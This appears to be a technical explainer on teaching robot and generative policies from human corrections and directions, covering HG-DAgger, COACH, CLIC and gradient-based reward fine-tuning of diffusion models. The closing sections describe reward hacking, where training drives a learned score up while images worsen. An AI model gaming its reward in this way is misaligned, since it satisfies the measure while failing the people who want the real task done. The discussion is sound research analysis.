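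*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) let laypeople change the structure of the policy as well as its parameters. Participants taught a car to drive in a racing game by giving instructions and demonstrations. A language model turned the instructions into a small program with named quantities, and the demonstrations set its weights by gradient descent. One such program calculated the steering as a weighted sum of the road's sideways offset, the road's direction and the car's heading, much like the two-parameter policy with one more term. The software also described the program in plain English so that participants could see what to change. Some of them used its variable names in new instructions. One participant corrected a parameter directly by writing "Desired speed is 70".

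The study had 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave only demonstrations to an ordinary neural network. On the training track, the two groups' policies drove at average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6, a difference well within chance. The InterPReT group needed 44% less demonstration data, and its policies drove faster in new conditions, with average speeds about 8 points higher on unfamiliar tracks and 11 points higher when the researchers added noise to the controls. Participants found the two systems equally easy to use.

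Some of the advantage could have come from the language model's own knowledge of driving. However, when Zhu and colleagues had the model design a policy without human instructions and trained that policy on the same demonstrations, the policy performed worse, so people's advice also contributed. The system can't follow an instruction such as "go faster than my demonstrations", because the weights come entirely from the demonstrations. It was also given clean measurements of the road, which a real car would have to extract from camera images.

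### Why this breaks down in a large neural network

In all these cases, someone can say what each parameter is for. A large neural network has no such description of its parameters, and there are three obstacles to correcting them directly.

One difficulty is that many settings of the parameters give the same behaviour. For example, a small steering network might have two internal units, A and B, each of which computes a weighted sum of s1 and s2. The network's output is a weighted sum of the two units' values. If A passes on s1 with output weight 0.7 and B passes on s2 with output weight 0.1, then in state (2, 1) the network steers 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.5, which is correct. If the units are exchanged, so that A passes on s2 with output weight 0.1 and B passes on s1 with output weight 0.7, all six numbers in the network change, but it steers exactly as before in every state. For a layer of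 1,000 units, the number of possible orders has more than 2,500 digits. A parameter therefore has no single correct value, and a teacher can't say that it is too low without reference to all the others.

Individual parameters also have no readable meaning. Raising the weight from s1 to unit A makes the car steer more if A's output weight is positive and less if it is negative. In a deep network, the effect passes through many more layers and can change sign from one state to the next. A person who sees the car swing across its lane cannot trace the fault to a particular parameter among billions.

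A neural-network teacher has a full set of good parameters, but they don't fit a different student. In the software-repair experiments that used a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, so most of the teacher's parameters had no counterpart in the student. Equal size would not solve the problem. Suppose the teacher is the first steering network above and the student is the second. Both steer perfectly in state (2, 1). If we move each of the student's parameters halfway to the teacher's, both units compute 0.5·s1 + 0.5·s2 and both output weights become 0.4. The student then steers 1.2, which is worse than before.

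### How far direct editing gets

*Model editing* changes selected weights of a trained network to fix particular errors while disturbing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. ROME, a well-known example from 2022, alters individual facts in a language model. The person requesting the edit states the fact, and an algorithm computes the weight changes.

*HypoLoop* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model more of the decision. In each of its 22 scientific prediction tasks, new measurements reveal errors in an existing network. The language model reads a description of the network and a summary of its errors, then proposes which weights to edit and which errors should count most. A numerical solver calculates the new values by fitting the measurements, with penalties for large edits and, if the language model's plan includes this, for changes to predictions on other inputs.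 The software keeps an edit only if it passes a validation test.

One of the networks estimates distances from photographs, and on 12 images it had overestimated them by 1.4 metres on average. The language model proposed counting overestimates more heavily. With the same 33 editable weights, this reduced the relative validation error from 0.895 to 0.775, while counting underestimates more heavily raised it to 1.437. The location of the edits can matter even more. In a network that predicts a simple kind of fluid flow, letting the language model choose a new location roughly halved the error compared with a fixed one, with about the same number of edited weights.

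The overall results were less impressive. When the language model DeepSeek revised the fitting rules within a fixed pool of weights, the edited network did worse on 9 of the 22 tasks than the best ordinary way of using the same measurements. These are also specialised scientific networks, so we can infer little from them about editing the general behaviour of a large language model.

Even here, the teacher does not specify how the weights should change. The language model identifies where to look and which errors matter, but the values come from measured errors in the network's output. This may soon change, since *HypoLoop* cites several papers from November 2026 in which language models work directly on another network's weights. For now, the dependable way to change a large network is to correct its output and calculate the parameter changes from that correction.

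### Why a correction to the action is enough

The calculation uses the *chain rule* from calculus. Let L be the loss, a the action and θ the policy's parameters. Changing θ affects the loss only by changing the action, so

∂L/∂θ = (∂a/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂a

The last factor is the *action gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the action changes slightly. The first factor, ∂a/∂θ, measures how the action responds to each parameter. If there are several controls, it is a table with one row per control and one column per parameter. The raised T swaps the table's rows and columns so that the two factors can be multiplied.

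The teacher has to supply only the action gradient. For an arm with seven joints, that is seven numbers, however many parameters the policy has. The other factor depends only on the learner's policy, which the computer can inspect. *Backpropagation*, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, calculates the product of the two efficiently, even for billions of parameters. Nobody has to know what any parameter means, and the teacher can have a different network or none.

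In the steering example, the policy is a = θ1·s1 + θ2·s2 with θ = (0.5, 0). In state (2, 1) it outputs 1.0, and the teacher says 1.5. This time let the loss be ½(a − 1.5)², where the ½ simplifies the derivative.

- The action gradient is a − 1.5 = −0.5. It is negative because steering more would reduce the loss.
- The action's response to the parameters is (s1, s2) = (2, 1).
- The parameter gradient is their product, (−1.0, −0.5).
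- A step of size 0.1 against the gradient gives θ = (0.5, 0) + 0.1 × (1.0, 0.5) = (0.6, 0.05).
- The new action is 0.6 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.25, which halves the error.

The teacher said nothing about θ, yet both parameters changed, including the neglected θ2. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the preference perceptron's update in the same way, by defining a loss for choosing a different action from the teacher's and differentiating it with respect to the weights. The action gradient can also come from a model that has learned to score actions, instead of from a person.

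The learner can use the chain rule to work out how to reach the right action, but not which of the many suitable policies to end up with. As it repeats the step above, its policy approaches (0.7, 0.1), the nearest policy to the starting point that outputs 1.5. This differs from the two policies compared earlier, (0.75, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which also output 1.5.

A correction in another state narrows the choice of parameters. Suppose we want θ = (0.5, 0.5), and the car, now with θ = (0.7, 0.1), reaches state (2, −1). The policy outputs 1.3 and the teacher says 0.5. The action gradient is 0.8, the response to the parameters is (2, −1), and the same step size gives θ = (0.54, 0.18). θ1 is now much closer to 0.5 and θ2 slightly closer. Further corrections that alternate between the two states bring both as close to 0.5 as we like.

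## How does a learner use a corrected action or a direction?

If the teacher says that the wheel should be at 1.5, the learner can compare its own output with 1.5 and use the chain rule to turn the difference into a change of parameters. The designer still has to decide which corrections to train on, how much weight to give each, and whether to retrain the learner while the teacher is still correcting it. If the teacher only says "steer more", the training algorithm also has to choose a target value, which can help at first but do harm later.

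### Retraining on interventions

HG-DAgger, the human-gated method, treats interventions as extra demonstrations. In their driving experiment, Kelly and colleagues first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 10,000 labels from a human driver. After each of five rounds of correction, they trained the next policy on the original labels and those from all interventions so far. A round normally added 2,000 labels, but the last added fewer because the learner seldom needed help by then.

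The timing of the takeovers also gave the software a usable danger signal, although nobody had defined danger for it. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the software recorded how much they disagreed each time the person took the wheel. Kelly and colleagues averaged the last quarter of these readings to get a threshold. In simulation, runs that began with disagreement above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that began below it.

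HG-DAgger weights every label equally, so a few minutes of corrections can have little effect among hours of demonstrations. Weighted methods draw the corrections more often during training. If corrections make up 10% of the samples but half of the training draws, each correction counts nine times as much as any other sample. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) works this way, drawing equally from corrections and unassisted driving. Sirius, a 2023 method, also gives corrections half of the draws, but fills the rest with the original demonstrations first. It gives little weight to what the learner did just before a takeover, since those actions probably led to the trouble.

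Both weighted methods can use the learner's own actions as labels, which is risky because the person may have let a small error pass.

### Should the learner change while the teacher is correcting it?

Collecting all the corrections from one version of the learner and retraining once at the end is simplest, but the retrained learner gets into new situations, where it makes new mistakes that nobody has corrected. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, measured how much this matters in two simulated household tasks. In one, the learner had to pick up and place strawberries, and in the other it had to open a fridge and pick up a radio. A person decided when to take over, and a motion planner produced the corrective movements. In one condition, the learner stayed the same for 100 episodes. In the other, the researchers retrained it after every 25 episodes, each time from the same starting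 weights and on all the data so far.

They tried both schedules with four ways of using the data. Besides HG-DAgger and Sirius, they tested cloning everything, including the robot's unassisted actions, and a *residual* method, which leaves the original policy alone and trains a second network to adjust its output. These are the final success rates:

| Use of the data | Strawberries, one batch | Strawberries, four rounds | Fridge, one batch | Fridge, four rounds |
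|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 89.2% | 92.8% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Cloning everything | 14.8% | 10.8% | 79.2% | 88.0% |
| Sirius | 76.0% | 78.8% | 73.2% | 71.6% |
| Residual | 45.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 19.6% |

Updating the learner helped HG-DAgger on both tasks. The size of the gain on the fridge task is uncertain because the one-batch result had a standard deviation of 14.8 points across five evaluation seeds. The other methods benefited less consistently. Sirius dropped to 37.6% on the strawberry task after the third round, then recovered.

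The choice of data mattered more than the schedule. The strawberry policy succeeded 53.2% of the time before any corrections, so cloning everything made it much worse. Another 100 demonstrations raised its success rate only to 55.6%, while 100 corrected episodes with a fixed learner raised it to 89.2%. On the fridge task, extra demonstrations lowered the success rate from 39.6% to 30.4%.

Ai and colleagues then used four rounds of HG-DAgger on six tasks with real robots, such as boxing up books and making popcorn. Average success across all eight tasks rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, compared with 58.3% after the same number of extra demonstrations. Humans were in control for 72% less time per episode in the fourth round than in the first, although someone still had to watch throughout.

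### Relabelling the robot's old runs

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does unassisted, which is usually most of the data. When Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, taught a robot arm to pick tomatoes, they recorded 5,700 samples of human correction and 19,200 of the robot acting by itself. The unassisted recordings show situations that the robot really meets, but the actions in them may be wrong. Their method, SeRA, keeps the situations and replaces the actions:

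1. The software saves a copy of the policy after every round of training.
2. It runs the later copies on the old observations and takes the newest copy's action as the proposed label.
3. It accepts the label only if there are at least ten later copies and their actions nearly agree.
4. It trains the policy to act within a certain distance of the label. That distance is the gap between the label and what the robot originally did.

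Suppose the car once steered 1.0 in the state (2, 1) without help, and later copies all steer 1.3. The gap is 0.3, so any angle within 0.3 of 1.3 is acceptable. That range runs from 1.0 to 1.6 and includes the correct angle, 1.5. Training on exactly 1.3 would reinforce the remaining error. With a single control, the range includes the correct angle if the later copies have removed at least half of the original error.

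Li and colleagues compared SeRA with a baseline that learned only from corrections, on five simulated tasks with a simulated teacher. When each method collected its own data, SeRA did better than the baseline on all five. The largest gain, from 57.9% to 79.8%, was on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. IWR and Sirius, which imitate the robot's old actions, did worse than the baseline on all five.

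Careless relabelling can be worse than none. On a three-piece assembly task with a fixed set of data, SeRA succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 97.1% without any relabelling. Success fell to 36.3% when the policy had to match the new labels almost exactly, and to 9.5% when the software accepted them without checking for agreement.

On the real tomato plant, SeRA succeeded in 80% of trials and the baseline in 40%. These policies plan several actions at a time, and the baseline discarded any sequence that the teacher had controlled only in part. Keeping the teacher's part of those sequences raised success to 60% before any relabelling, so half of the gain came from this simpler change. Each method had only 20 trials, so the difference between 60% and 80% could easily be due to chance.

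### From a direction to a target

An early way to use relative corrections was the *advice operator*, a small program that turns advice into numbers. In *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2008) used such operators to teach a wheeled Segway robot to drive to a given position. The robot makes an attempt, the teacher gives advice, and an operator applies it to the actions recorded during the attempt. An operator for "turn more tightly" might increase each steering angle by 20%. The altered attempt then joins the training data.

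The advice improved the robot's accuracy and success rate, and worked at least as well as further demonstrations. In a follow-up study, feedback improved the policy more than extra examples did and produced a smaller dataset (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012, *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*). The drawback is that someone who knows the task well has to define the operators beforehand (Jauhri, Celemin and Kober, 2020, *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*).

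The corrective COACH needs no operators, and the teacher can use it while the robot is moving. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Motor Skills using Policy Search and Human Corrective Advice*, describe how it works:

1. The teacher presses one key for "more" (h = +1) or another for "less" (h = −1).
2. The algorithm assumes that the action was wrong by a fixed amount e, so the error is h·e.
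3. As TAMER does with scores, it spreads the correction over several recent actions.
4. A second model, H(s), learns to predict which key the teacher will press in state s, on a scale from −1 to +1. The size of this prediction sets the learning rate: α = |H(s)| + 0.05.
5. The parameters change by Δθ = α·h·e·Φ(s), where Φ(s) lists the features of the state that the policy weighs.

The prediction H(s) allows a teacher with only two keys to ask for large or small changes. In the steering example, the features are the state, (2, 1). With e = 0.2, pressing "more" changes the output in that state by α × 0.2 × (2² + 1²), which equals α. If |H| is 0.05, the wheel moves from 1.0 to 1.1. If the teacher keeps pressing "more", |H| rises towards 1 and each press has a larger effect. Once the wheel goes past 1.5, the teacher alternates between the two keys. |H| then falls towards 0, and the changes become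 small enough for fine adjustment.

Celemin and colleagues tested the method with five people, who taught a simulated arm to write six letters. Each person first recorded five demonstrations of every letter. Correcting the arm during five more attempts reduced the average error by 80%, while recording five more demonstrations reduced it by about 40%. Most of the improvement came in the first corrected attempt, which reduced the error by 73%. The task favours relative corrections because the participants could see the target letter and always knew which way the pen should go.

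For harder movements, Celemin and colleagues combined the corrections with reinforcement learning, so that a measured reward could filter out bad ones. A real robot learned to swing a ball into a cup about four times faster with this combination than with reinforcement learning alone.

### Deep COACH

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the method to neural networks. Their version, D-COACH, replaces the model H with a memory of past corrections. Each correction becomes an ordinary label:

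target = learner's action + e·h

The network trains on the new label straight away. According to *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, this ensures that the teacher's latest correction has an immediate effect. The network then trains on a random batch from the memory and repeats this at regular intervals, so one key press can contribute to many updates.

The memory made a large difference in tests with simulated teachers. A learner with a memory and a teacher who was wrong 20% of the time improved faster than one with a perfect teacher and no memory. In a car-racing game, an experienced person spent about 75 minutes training a policy whose only input was the screen image. The policy scored 903 on average, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Three standard reinforcement learning methods had scored between 343 and 652, though another had reached 906.

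The human teachers in this game did better when one key changed several controls at once. The "forward" key, for instance, raised the accelerator and reduced the brake. Teachers didn't have to correct each control separately, but the designers had to know in advance which controls belong together.

### Correcting the next state

In TIPS, the next-state method of Jauhri and colleagues, the software turns a key press into a desired state, such as a new position for a robot's hand:

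desired next state = current state + e·h

The learner then has to find an action that leads to the desired state. An *inverse model* would calculate the action directly from the current and desired states. Jauhri and colleagues decided against one because the teacher may mention only part of the state, such as the hand's height, and because there may be no action that reaches the desired state in a single step. Instead, they use a *forward model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The learner tries up to 1,000 random actions in this model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to what the teacher wanted. The robot carries out that action immediately, and the policy also trains on it as a label.

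Their user study had 22 sets of trials with people who had never seen the tasks. Each person trained one learner with TIPS and another with D-COACH, in varying order. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, moving a simulated arm to a target and landing a spacecraft. On the pole and arm tasks, learners improved in fewer episodes with TIPS, and participants rated the mental demand about 40% and 16% lower, respectively.

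The spacecraft task showed no such benefit. Participants rated the mental demand the same for both methods and found TIPS more frustrating (0.73 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1). They could keep the craft stable but struggled to land it. Jauhri and colleagues note that errors in the forward model can make the actions irregular, which gives the teacher more to correct, and this task was harder to model than the pole.

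With TIPS, a real robot arm also learned to lower a swinging ball into a cup after 60 half-minute episodes. All these tasks had at most two controls. With many more controls, trying random actions would take too much computation.

### Why stored corrections go stale

The memory that helped D-COACH also causes a problem, because stored corrections can become outdated. With a step of e = 0.2, D-COACH stores "steer more" at an angle of 1.0 as the target 1.2. This label helps at first, since 1.2 is closer to the correct angle than 1.0. After a few more corrections, however, the learner steers 1.4. If the algorithm now draws the old label from the memory, the loss is ½(1.4 − 1.2)² and its gradient is +0.2, so a step against the gradient turns the wheel back towards 1.2, even though the teacher asked for more steering.

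An absolute correction of 1.5 stays correct as the learner changes, but a relative correction may not, because it depends on how the learner was acting when the teacher gave it. This is easy to miss when the relative correction is written as the label 1.2, which looks like an absolute correction.

D-COACH limits the damage by keeping only the latest corrections, 200 in a pole-balancing task and 1,000 in the racing game. But Li and colleagues, who developed CLIC, observe that a learner with a short memory overfits to its most recent attempts.

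A later version, batched D-COACH, predicts what the teacher would say about the learner's current action. If the learner steers 1.4, the prediction should be "more", and adding a step of 0.2 gives a new target of 1.6. The target is now up to date, but its accuracy depends on the prediction, and the size of the step is still arbitrary.

### Training on a set of acceptable actions

CLIC avoids the problem because it treats a correction as a set of acceptable actions. If the teacher says "steer more" at 1.0 and the step is 0.2, the simplest set is every action above 1.1. When the learner reaches 1.4, its action is in this set, so the old correction doesn't pull the policy back.

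The loss measures how much probability the policy gives to the acceptable set A:

loss = −log π(a ∈ A | s)

Suppose the policy chooses 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only 1.2 and 1.4 are in the set, and their total probability is 0.4, so the loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92. If training raises the total to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss doesn't depend on how the policy divides this probability between 1.2 and 1.4.

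Steering angles are continuous, so the software can't simply add up probabilities like this. Instead, it draws several hundred candidate actions from the policy and calculates a target distribution over them:

target(a) ∝ m(a) · π(a | s)

Here m(a) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly action a belongs to the set. Training then reduces the policy's *KL divergence* (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from this target. If m is 1 inside the set and 0 outside, the target probabilities in the example are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence is again 0.92.

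In practice m changes gradually at the boundary:

m(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/T))

where x is how much closer the action is to 1.2 than to 1.0. With T = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used for sets of this kind, m is 0.12 for an angle of 1.0, 0.5 for 1.1 and 0.88 for 1.4. A much sharper boundary was difficult for the network to learn, while a much softer one hardly distinguished good actions from bad ones.

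The factor π(a | s) makes the update favour acceptable actions that are already likely under the current policy. This matters because the set "everything above 1.1" also contains 3.0, which would send the car off the road. If the target gave all acceptable actions equal weight, it would push the policy towards 3.0 as much as towards 1.4. Li and colleagues tried equal weighting and got much worse results.

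One correction leaves many wrong actions in the set, which later corrections have to remove. Li and colleagues prove that the set eventually contains only right actions if the learner keeps trying actions from it, the teacher has some chance of correcting each wrong one, and the set from each correction includes at least one right action. The proof concerns repeated corrections in exactly the same state, which a real robot rarely receives. CLIC relies on the network to apply what it learns to similar states.

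A simpler version, CLIC-Explicit, is for policies that output a single action. It uses a *hinge loss*, which is positive while the policy's output is closer to 1.0 than to 1.2 and zero otherwise. When the policy outputs 1.4, the loss is zero, so the old correction has no effect. This version is much faster to train, but it can't represent two good actions in the same state.

### CLIC in simulation

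Li and colleagues tested two main variants of CLIC. CLIC-Half keeps a cone of actions around the corrected direction, and CLIC-Circular keeps a ball around the teacher's action. The four simulated tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted teacher corrected the learner whenever the learner's action was too far from the teacher's, at most once every two steps. Each method had 160 episodes to learn a task, and the researchers ran each experiment three times.

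The table gives average success rates, where 1 is perfect. A *diffusion policy* is a neural network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. It can represent several good actions for the same state.

| Method | Accurate actions | Actions with Gaussian noise | Directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC-Half | 0.954 | 0.906 | 0.933 |
| CLIC-Circular | 0.974 | 0.933 | 0 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.960 | 0.340 | 0.015 |
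| HG-DAgger | 0.776 | 0.172 | – |
| D-COACH | – | – | 0.393 |

With accurate corrections, training on sets had little advantage over training a diffusion policy on exact labels. HG-DAgger did nearly as well as the others on the can and two-armed lift tasks but succeeded only 42% of the time on the nut task. Its policy outputs a single action, which is a handicap when a task has more than one good solution. For example, if a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that averages the two would drive straight into it.

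The noise was large enough that if the learner steered 1.0 and the right angle was 1.5, a label would typically miss 1.5 by about 0.35. A diffusion policy is flexible enough to reproduce such errors, and it failed completely on two of the four tasks. HG-DAgger's simpler policy should partly average out the errors, but it did even worse, perhaps because it rarely had many labels for similar states. CLIC-Circular accepts both the label and actions near it, which often include the right action.

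When the teacher gave only directions, the implied action was always a small step from the learner's. Diffusion policy treated these implied actions as exact labels and failed because they became outdated. CLIC-Circular failed because its ball was too small. Suppose the learner steers at 1.0 and the teacher says "steer more". With a step of 0.2, the implied action is 1.2, and a ball with half that step as its radius contains only the angles from 1.1 to 1.3. The correct angle, 1.5, is outside the ball, which violates the third condition of the proof. CLIC-Half's cone has no upper limit, so it still contains 1.5.

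This comparison used the batched version of D-COACH, which predicts the teacher's response to the current action, so stale labels can't fully explain its score of 0.393. It still treats each predicted step as an exact target, and its policy outputs a single action. CLIC-Explicit has the same kind of policy and scored 0.652, which suggests that a good part of the difference comes from how the two methods interpret a correction. The difference was largest on the two-armed lift, where CLIC-Explicit scored 0.920 and D-COACH scored 0.115.

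Sets also help when the teacher corrects only part of an action. In one version of the two-armed lift, the teacher corrected one arm at a time. An exact label then includes the other arm's action, even if that action was wrong. CLIC-Half, which places little constraint on the uncorrected arm, succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 89.7% for diffusion policy.

The comparison favors CLIC in one respect, because the researchers adjusted the sets to the kind of feedback. They gave CLIC-Half a 30° cone for accurate and relative corrections and a 100° cone for noisy or partial ones, but a user may not know how noisy the teacher is. When the researchers made every direction wrong by 45°, success fell if the cone was narrower than 90°, because it then excluded the true direction.

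### CLIC on real robots

In the hardest real-world test, a robot arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one and choose which of the two to move first. A person trained CLIC-Half for 140 minutes with absolute corrections. Diffusion policy and an older cloning method then trained on the data CLIC-Half had collected. Each method was tested from ten of the most difficult starting positions. CLIC-Half succeeded in 80% of trials, diffusion policy in 30% and the older cloning method in 10%. When the researchers retrained CLIC-Half from scratch on the same data, it performed about as well as before, so its advantage came from how it used the corrections rather than from having collected them itself.

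Li and colleagues also taught the arm to catch a ball swinging on a string. The ball moved too fast for a person to demonstrate a catch with the available controls, but the teacher could say which way the hand should have moved, or whether it should have closed more. After 74 minutes of these corrections, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and it succeeded on the first attempt 40% of the time.

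In the third task, the arm poured marbles from a bottle into a small bowl, and the teacher could switch between the two forms of correction. At first the teacher took over and showed the movement, because the policy was still untrained and the bottle could move and tilt in six ways. From episode 16 the teacher gave only directions, which made small adjustments easier. The success rate rose from 60% in episode 26 to 90% by episode 41. Li and colleagues did not try other methods on the catching and pouring tasks, so the results show only that CLIC can learn these tasks.

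## Can a learned reward model supply the direction?

With CLIC or the corrective COACH, a person can correct the angle of a steering wheel by saying "more" or "less". A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3 million numbers, and no teacher could say which should rise and which should fall, but most people can say which of two pictures they prefer. A reward model learns from such preferences to score any picture, and the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel values gives a direction for all 3 million numbers at once.

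### From comparisons to a slope

Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two options. The standard way to fit a reward model assumes that people choose A over B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

which is the *logistic function* of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. When someone chooses A, the loss is −log P(A beats B), and a step against its gradient widens A's lead in proportion to 1 − P. If the model had given that choice a probability of 0.88, the push is only 0.12. The opposite choice would have produced a push of 0.88.

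Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, fitted an image model to about 800,000 comparisons, using the normal distribution in place of the logistic function. They tested it and several other models on four collections of human choices. On average, their model gave the preferred image the higher score 72.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3, the best of the others, and 65.3% for ImageReward, an older model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of the remaining errors probably reflect disagreement between people.

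Suppose that in state (2, 1) the fitted score of a steering angle a is −(a − 1.5)². Its derivative is −2(a − 1.5), which is +1 at the learner's angle of 1.0. The positive sign means "steer more", and the chain rule turns the derivative into changes to θ1 and θ2. The people who compared angles never had to give this direction. Unlike a label stored by D-COACH, the direction also stays up to date, because the computer recalculates it for the learner's current action. At 1.4 the derivative is only 0.2, and at 1.7 it is −0.4, which means "steer less".

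### Following a critic

A score for the immediate result isn't enough if an action's effects appear later. A *critic* is a model that estimates Q(s, a), which covers the rest of the task. It usually learns from the learner's own attempts: after each step, training moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the next state. If actions are continuous, the policy can follow the critic's slope uphill:

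change in θ ∝ average of (∂a/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂Q(s, a)/∂a

The average is over the states the learner visits, and a is the policy's output in each state. Silver and colleagues published this rule in 2014 as the *deterministic policy gradient*. "Deterministic" means that the policy outputs a single action instead of a probability for each possible action.

In imitation learning, the critic can be based on the teacher. The teacher's *cost-to-go* is the total cost of the rest of the task if the learner takes a given action and the teacher then takes over. AggreVaTe (2014), a successor to DAgger, trains on these costs instead of on action labels. If the cost-to-go has a usable slope, a continuous policy can follow it toward lower cost.

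The cost-to-go reflects how much an error matters, which a label leaves out. Suppose the correct steering angle is 1.5 both on an open road and beside a cliff, but the cost-to-go of steering at angle a is (a − 1.5)² on the road and 20(a − 1.5)² beside the cliff. If the learner steers at 1.0, a label produces the same correction in both places. The slope of the cost-to-go is −1 on the road and −20 beside the cliff, so the error beside the cliff has much more influence on training. But someone has to measure or estimate the cost-to-go, which can mean having the teacher finish the task from many different states.

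### Passing the slope into an image generator

A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of several dozen steps. Three methods from 2023, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, train such a generator on the slope of a reward model. Liu and colleagues' version of ReFL works as follows:

1. The generator starts from noise and a text prompt, and runs most of its 40 steps without recording what backpropagation would need.
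2. At a late step, the software starts recording and predicts the finished image directly from the partly cleaned one.
3. The reward model scores this prediction.
4. Backpropagation carries the slope of the score through the predicted image into the generator's parameters, which change to raise the score.

DRaFT instead runs the generator to the end and passes the reward gradient back from the finished image. Its variant DRaFT-K passes the gradient back through only the last K steps. AlignProp also sends reward gradients back through the denoising process. All of these methods need a differentiable reward model, and running one on full-size images takes a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues' model scores the compressed representation that the generator works in, which reduced peak memory by 51.4% compared with HPSv3.

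*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that many methods that look different, including ReFL, DRaFT and newer ones such as VGG-Flow and Adjoint Matching, can be written in the same form. At each step, the training target is the original generator's output plus a push towards higher expected reward. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate that push and how strongly they apply it at each step.

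An estimate from slopes varies little from one sample to the next, but it can be badly biased at the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise. At those steps, the predicted image is a blurred average of many possible pictures, so the reward model's slope for it carries little information about any of them. To reduce this bias, Lee and colleagues calculated the slope on finished images and gave the early steps more weight. Their redesigned versions of four existing methods raised rewards more efficiently than the originals, which included two kinds of method that used scores without slopes.

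### Why text usually gets only the score

A language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. No token lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the score of a text has no derivative with respect to the tokens chosen. The chain rule therefore doesn't apply at that step, even if the reward model is an ordinary neural network.

The score therefore usually enters as a reward. The learner samples several answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The update has the same form as in the score-based COACH, with a number based on the model's scores in place of the teacher's score. In GRPO, a popular method of this kind, that number is

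(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Image generators can also learn this way, which is useful when the score comes from a program with no derivative, such as one that reads the text in an image and checks it against the prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cause trouble by magnifying tiny differences in score. If two images score 0.500 and 0.501, GRPO gives them −1 and +1, as if they had scored 0 and 1. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, found that leaving out the division reduced over-optimisation somewhat but did not solve the problem.

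### Accurate scores with misleading slopes

A reward model can be accurate and still give bad directions. Let the true score of a steering angle be −(a − 1.5)², and suppose the fitted score has a small ripple in it:

fitted score = −(a − 1.5)² + 0.01·sin(100a)

The fitted score is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the derivative of the ripple is cos(100a), so the slope can be wrong by as much as 1, which is the size of the true slope at a = 1. At a = 1.16, the true slope is 0.68 but the fitted one is −0.29, which would mean "steer less". A learner that starts at a = 1.0 and follows the fitted slope in very small steps gets stuck at about 1.03, at the top of the first ripple. If it had compared the fitted scores at a = 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 instead, it would have chosen 1.5.

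Collecting more comparisons is a slow way to remove the ripple. The ripple changes the difference between two scores by at most 0.02, so it changes the probability that one angle beats another by at most half a percentage point. Detecting a change that small for a single pair of angles would take about 40,000 comparisons.

A reward model's small errors can add up across an image. Suppose an image has a million numbers, and each adds an error to the model's score that rises and falls by up to 0.01 as the number changes. In an ordinary picture these errors are unrelated and mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 7. A generator that follows the slope of the score can push all the errors to their maximum at once, for a total of 10,000. So a reward model that is accurate on ordinary pictures won't necessarily give good directions for changing them.

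Using the score as a reward avoids much of this problem, because the learner tries actions that are some distance apart. Suppose it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the angle of 1.0 and checks how the score varies with the noise. The noise covers several ripples, which nearly cancel out, so the estimated slope is close to the true value of 1. But the learner needs about 200 tries to bring the typical error down to 0.1. Lee and colleagues describe the same trade-off in image generators, where estimates from scores are unbiased but become very noisy at the late steps.

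Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked for this weakness in real reward models. They measured *sharpness*, the largest drop in score that a small change to the image can cause. They used DRaFT-K to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the slope of one reward model, HPSv2, and used two others, PickScore and ImageReward, to stand in for human preferences. Images at which HPSv2 was sharper tended to score lower on the other two, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.

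Sharpness and quality both change during training, so these correlations don't prove that one causes the other. Kim and Sim ran a better test by reducing the sharpness. They took the slope after making a small change, to either the image or the generator's parameters, that lowers the score. Each change reduced over-optimisation, and using both worked best. In one comparison, ordinary training raised the score it was using but lowered the others, while the modified version raised them all.

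### When the score rises and the images get worse

The score itself can be wrong, so avoiding slopes does not remove the problem. Training eventually finds images that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists visual artifacts and oversaturated colours among the signs.

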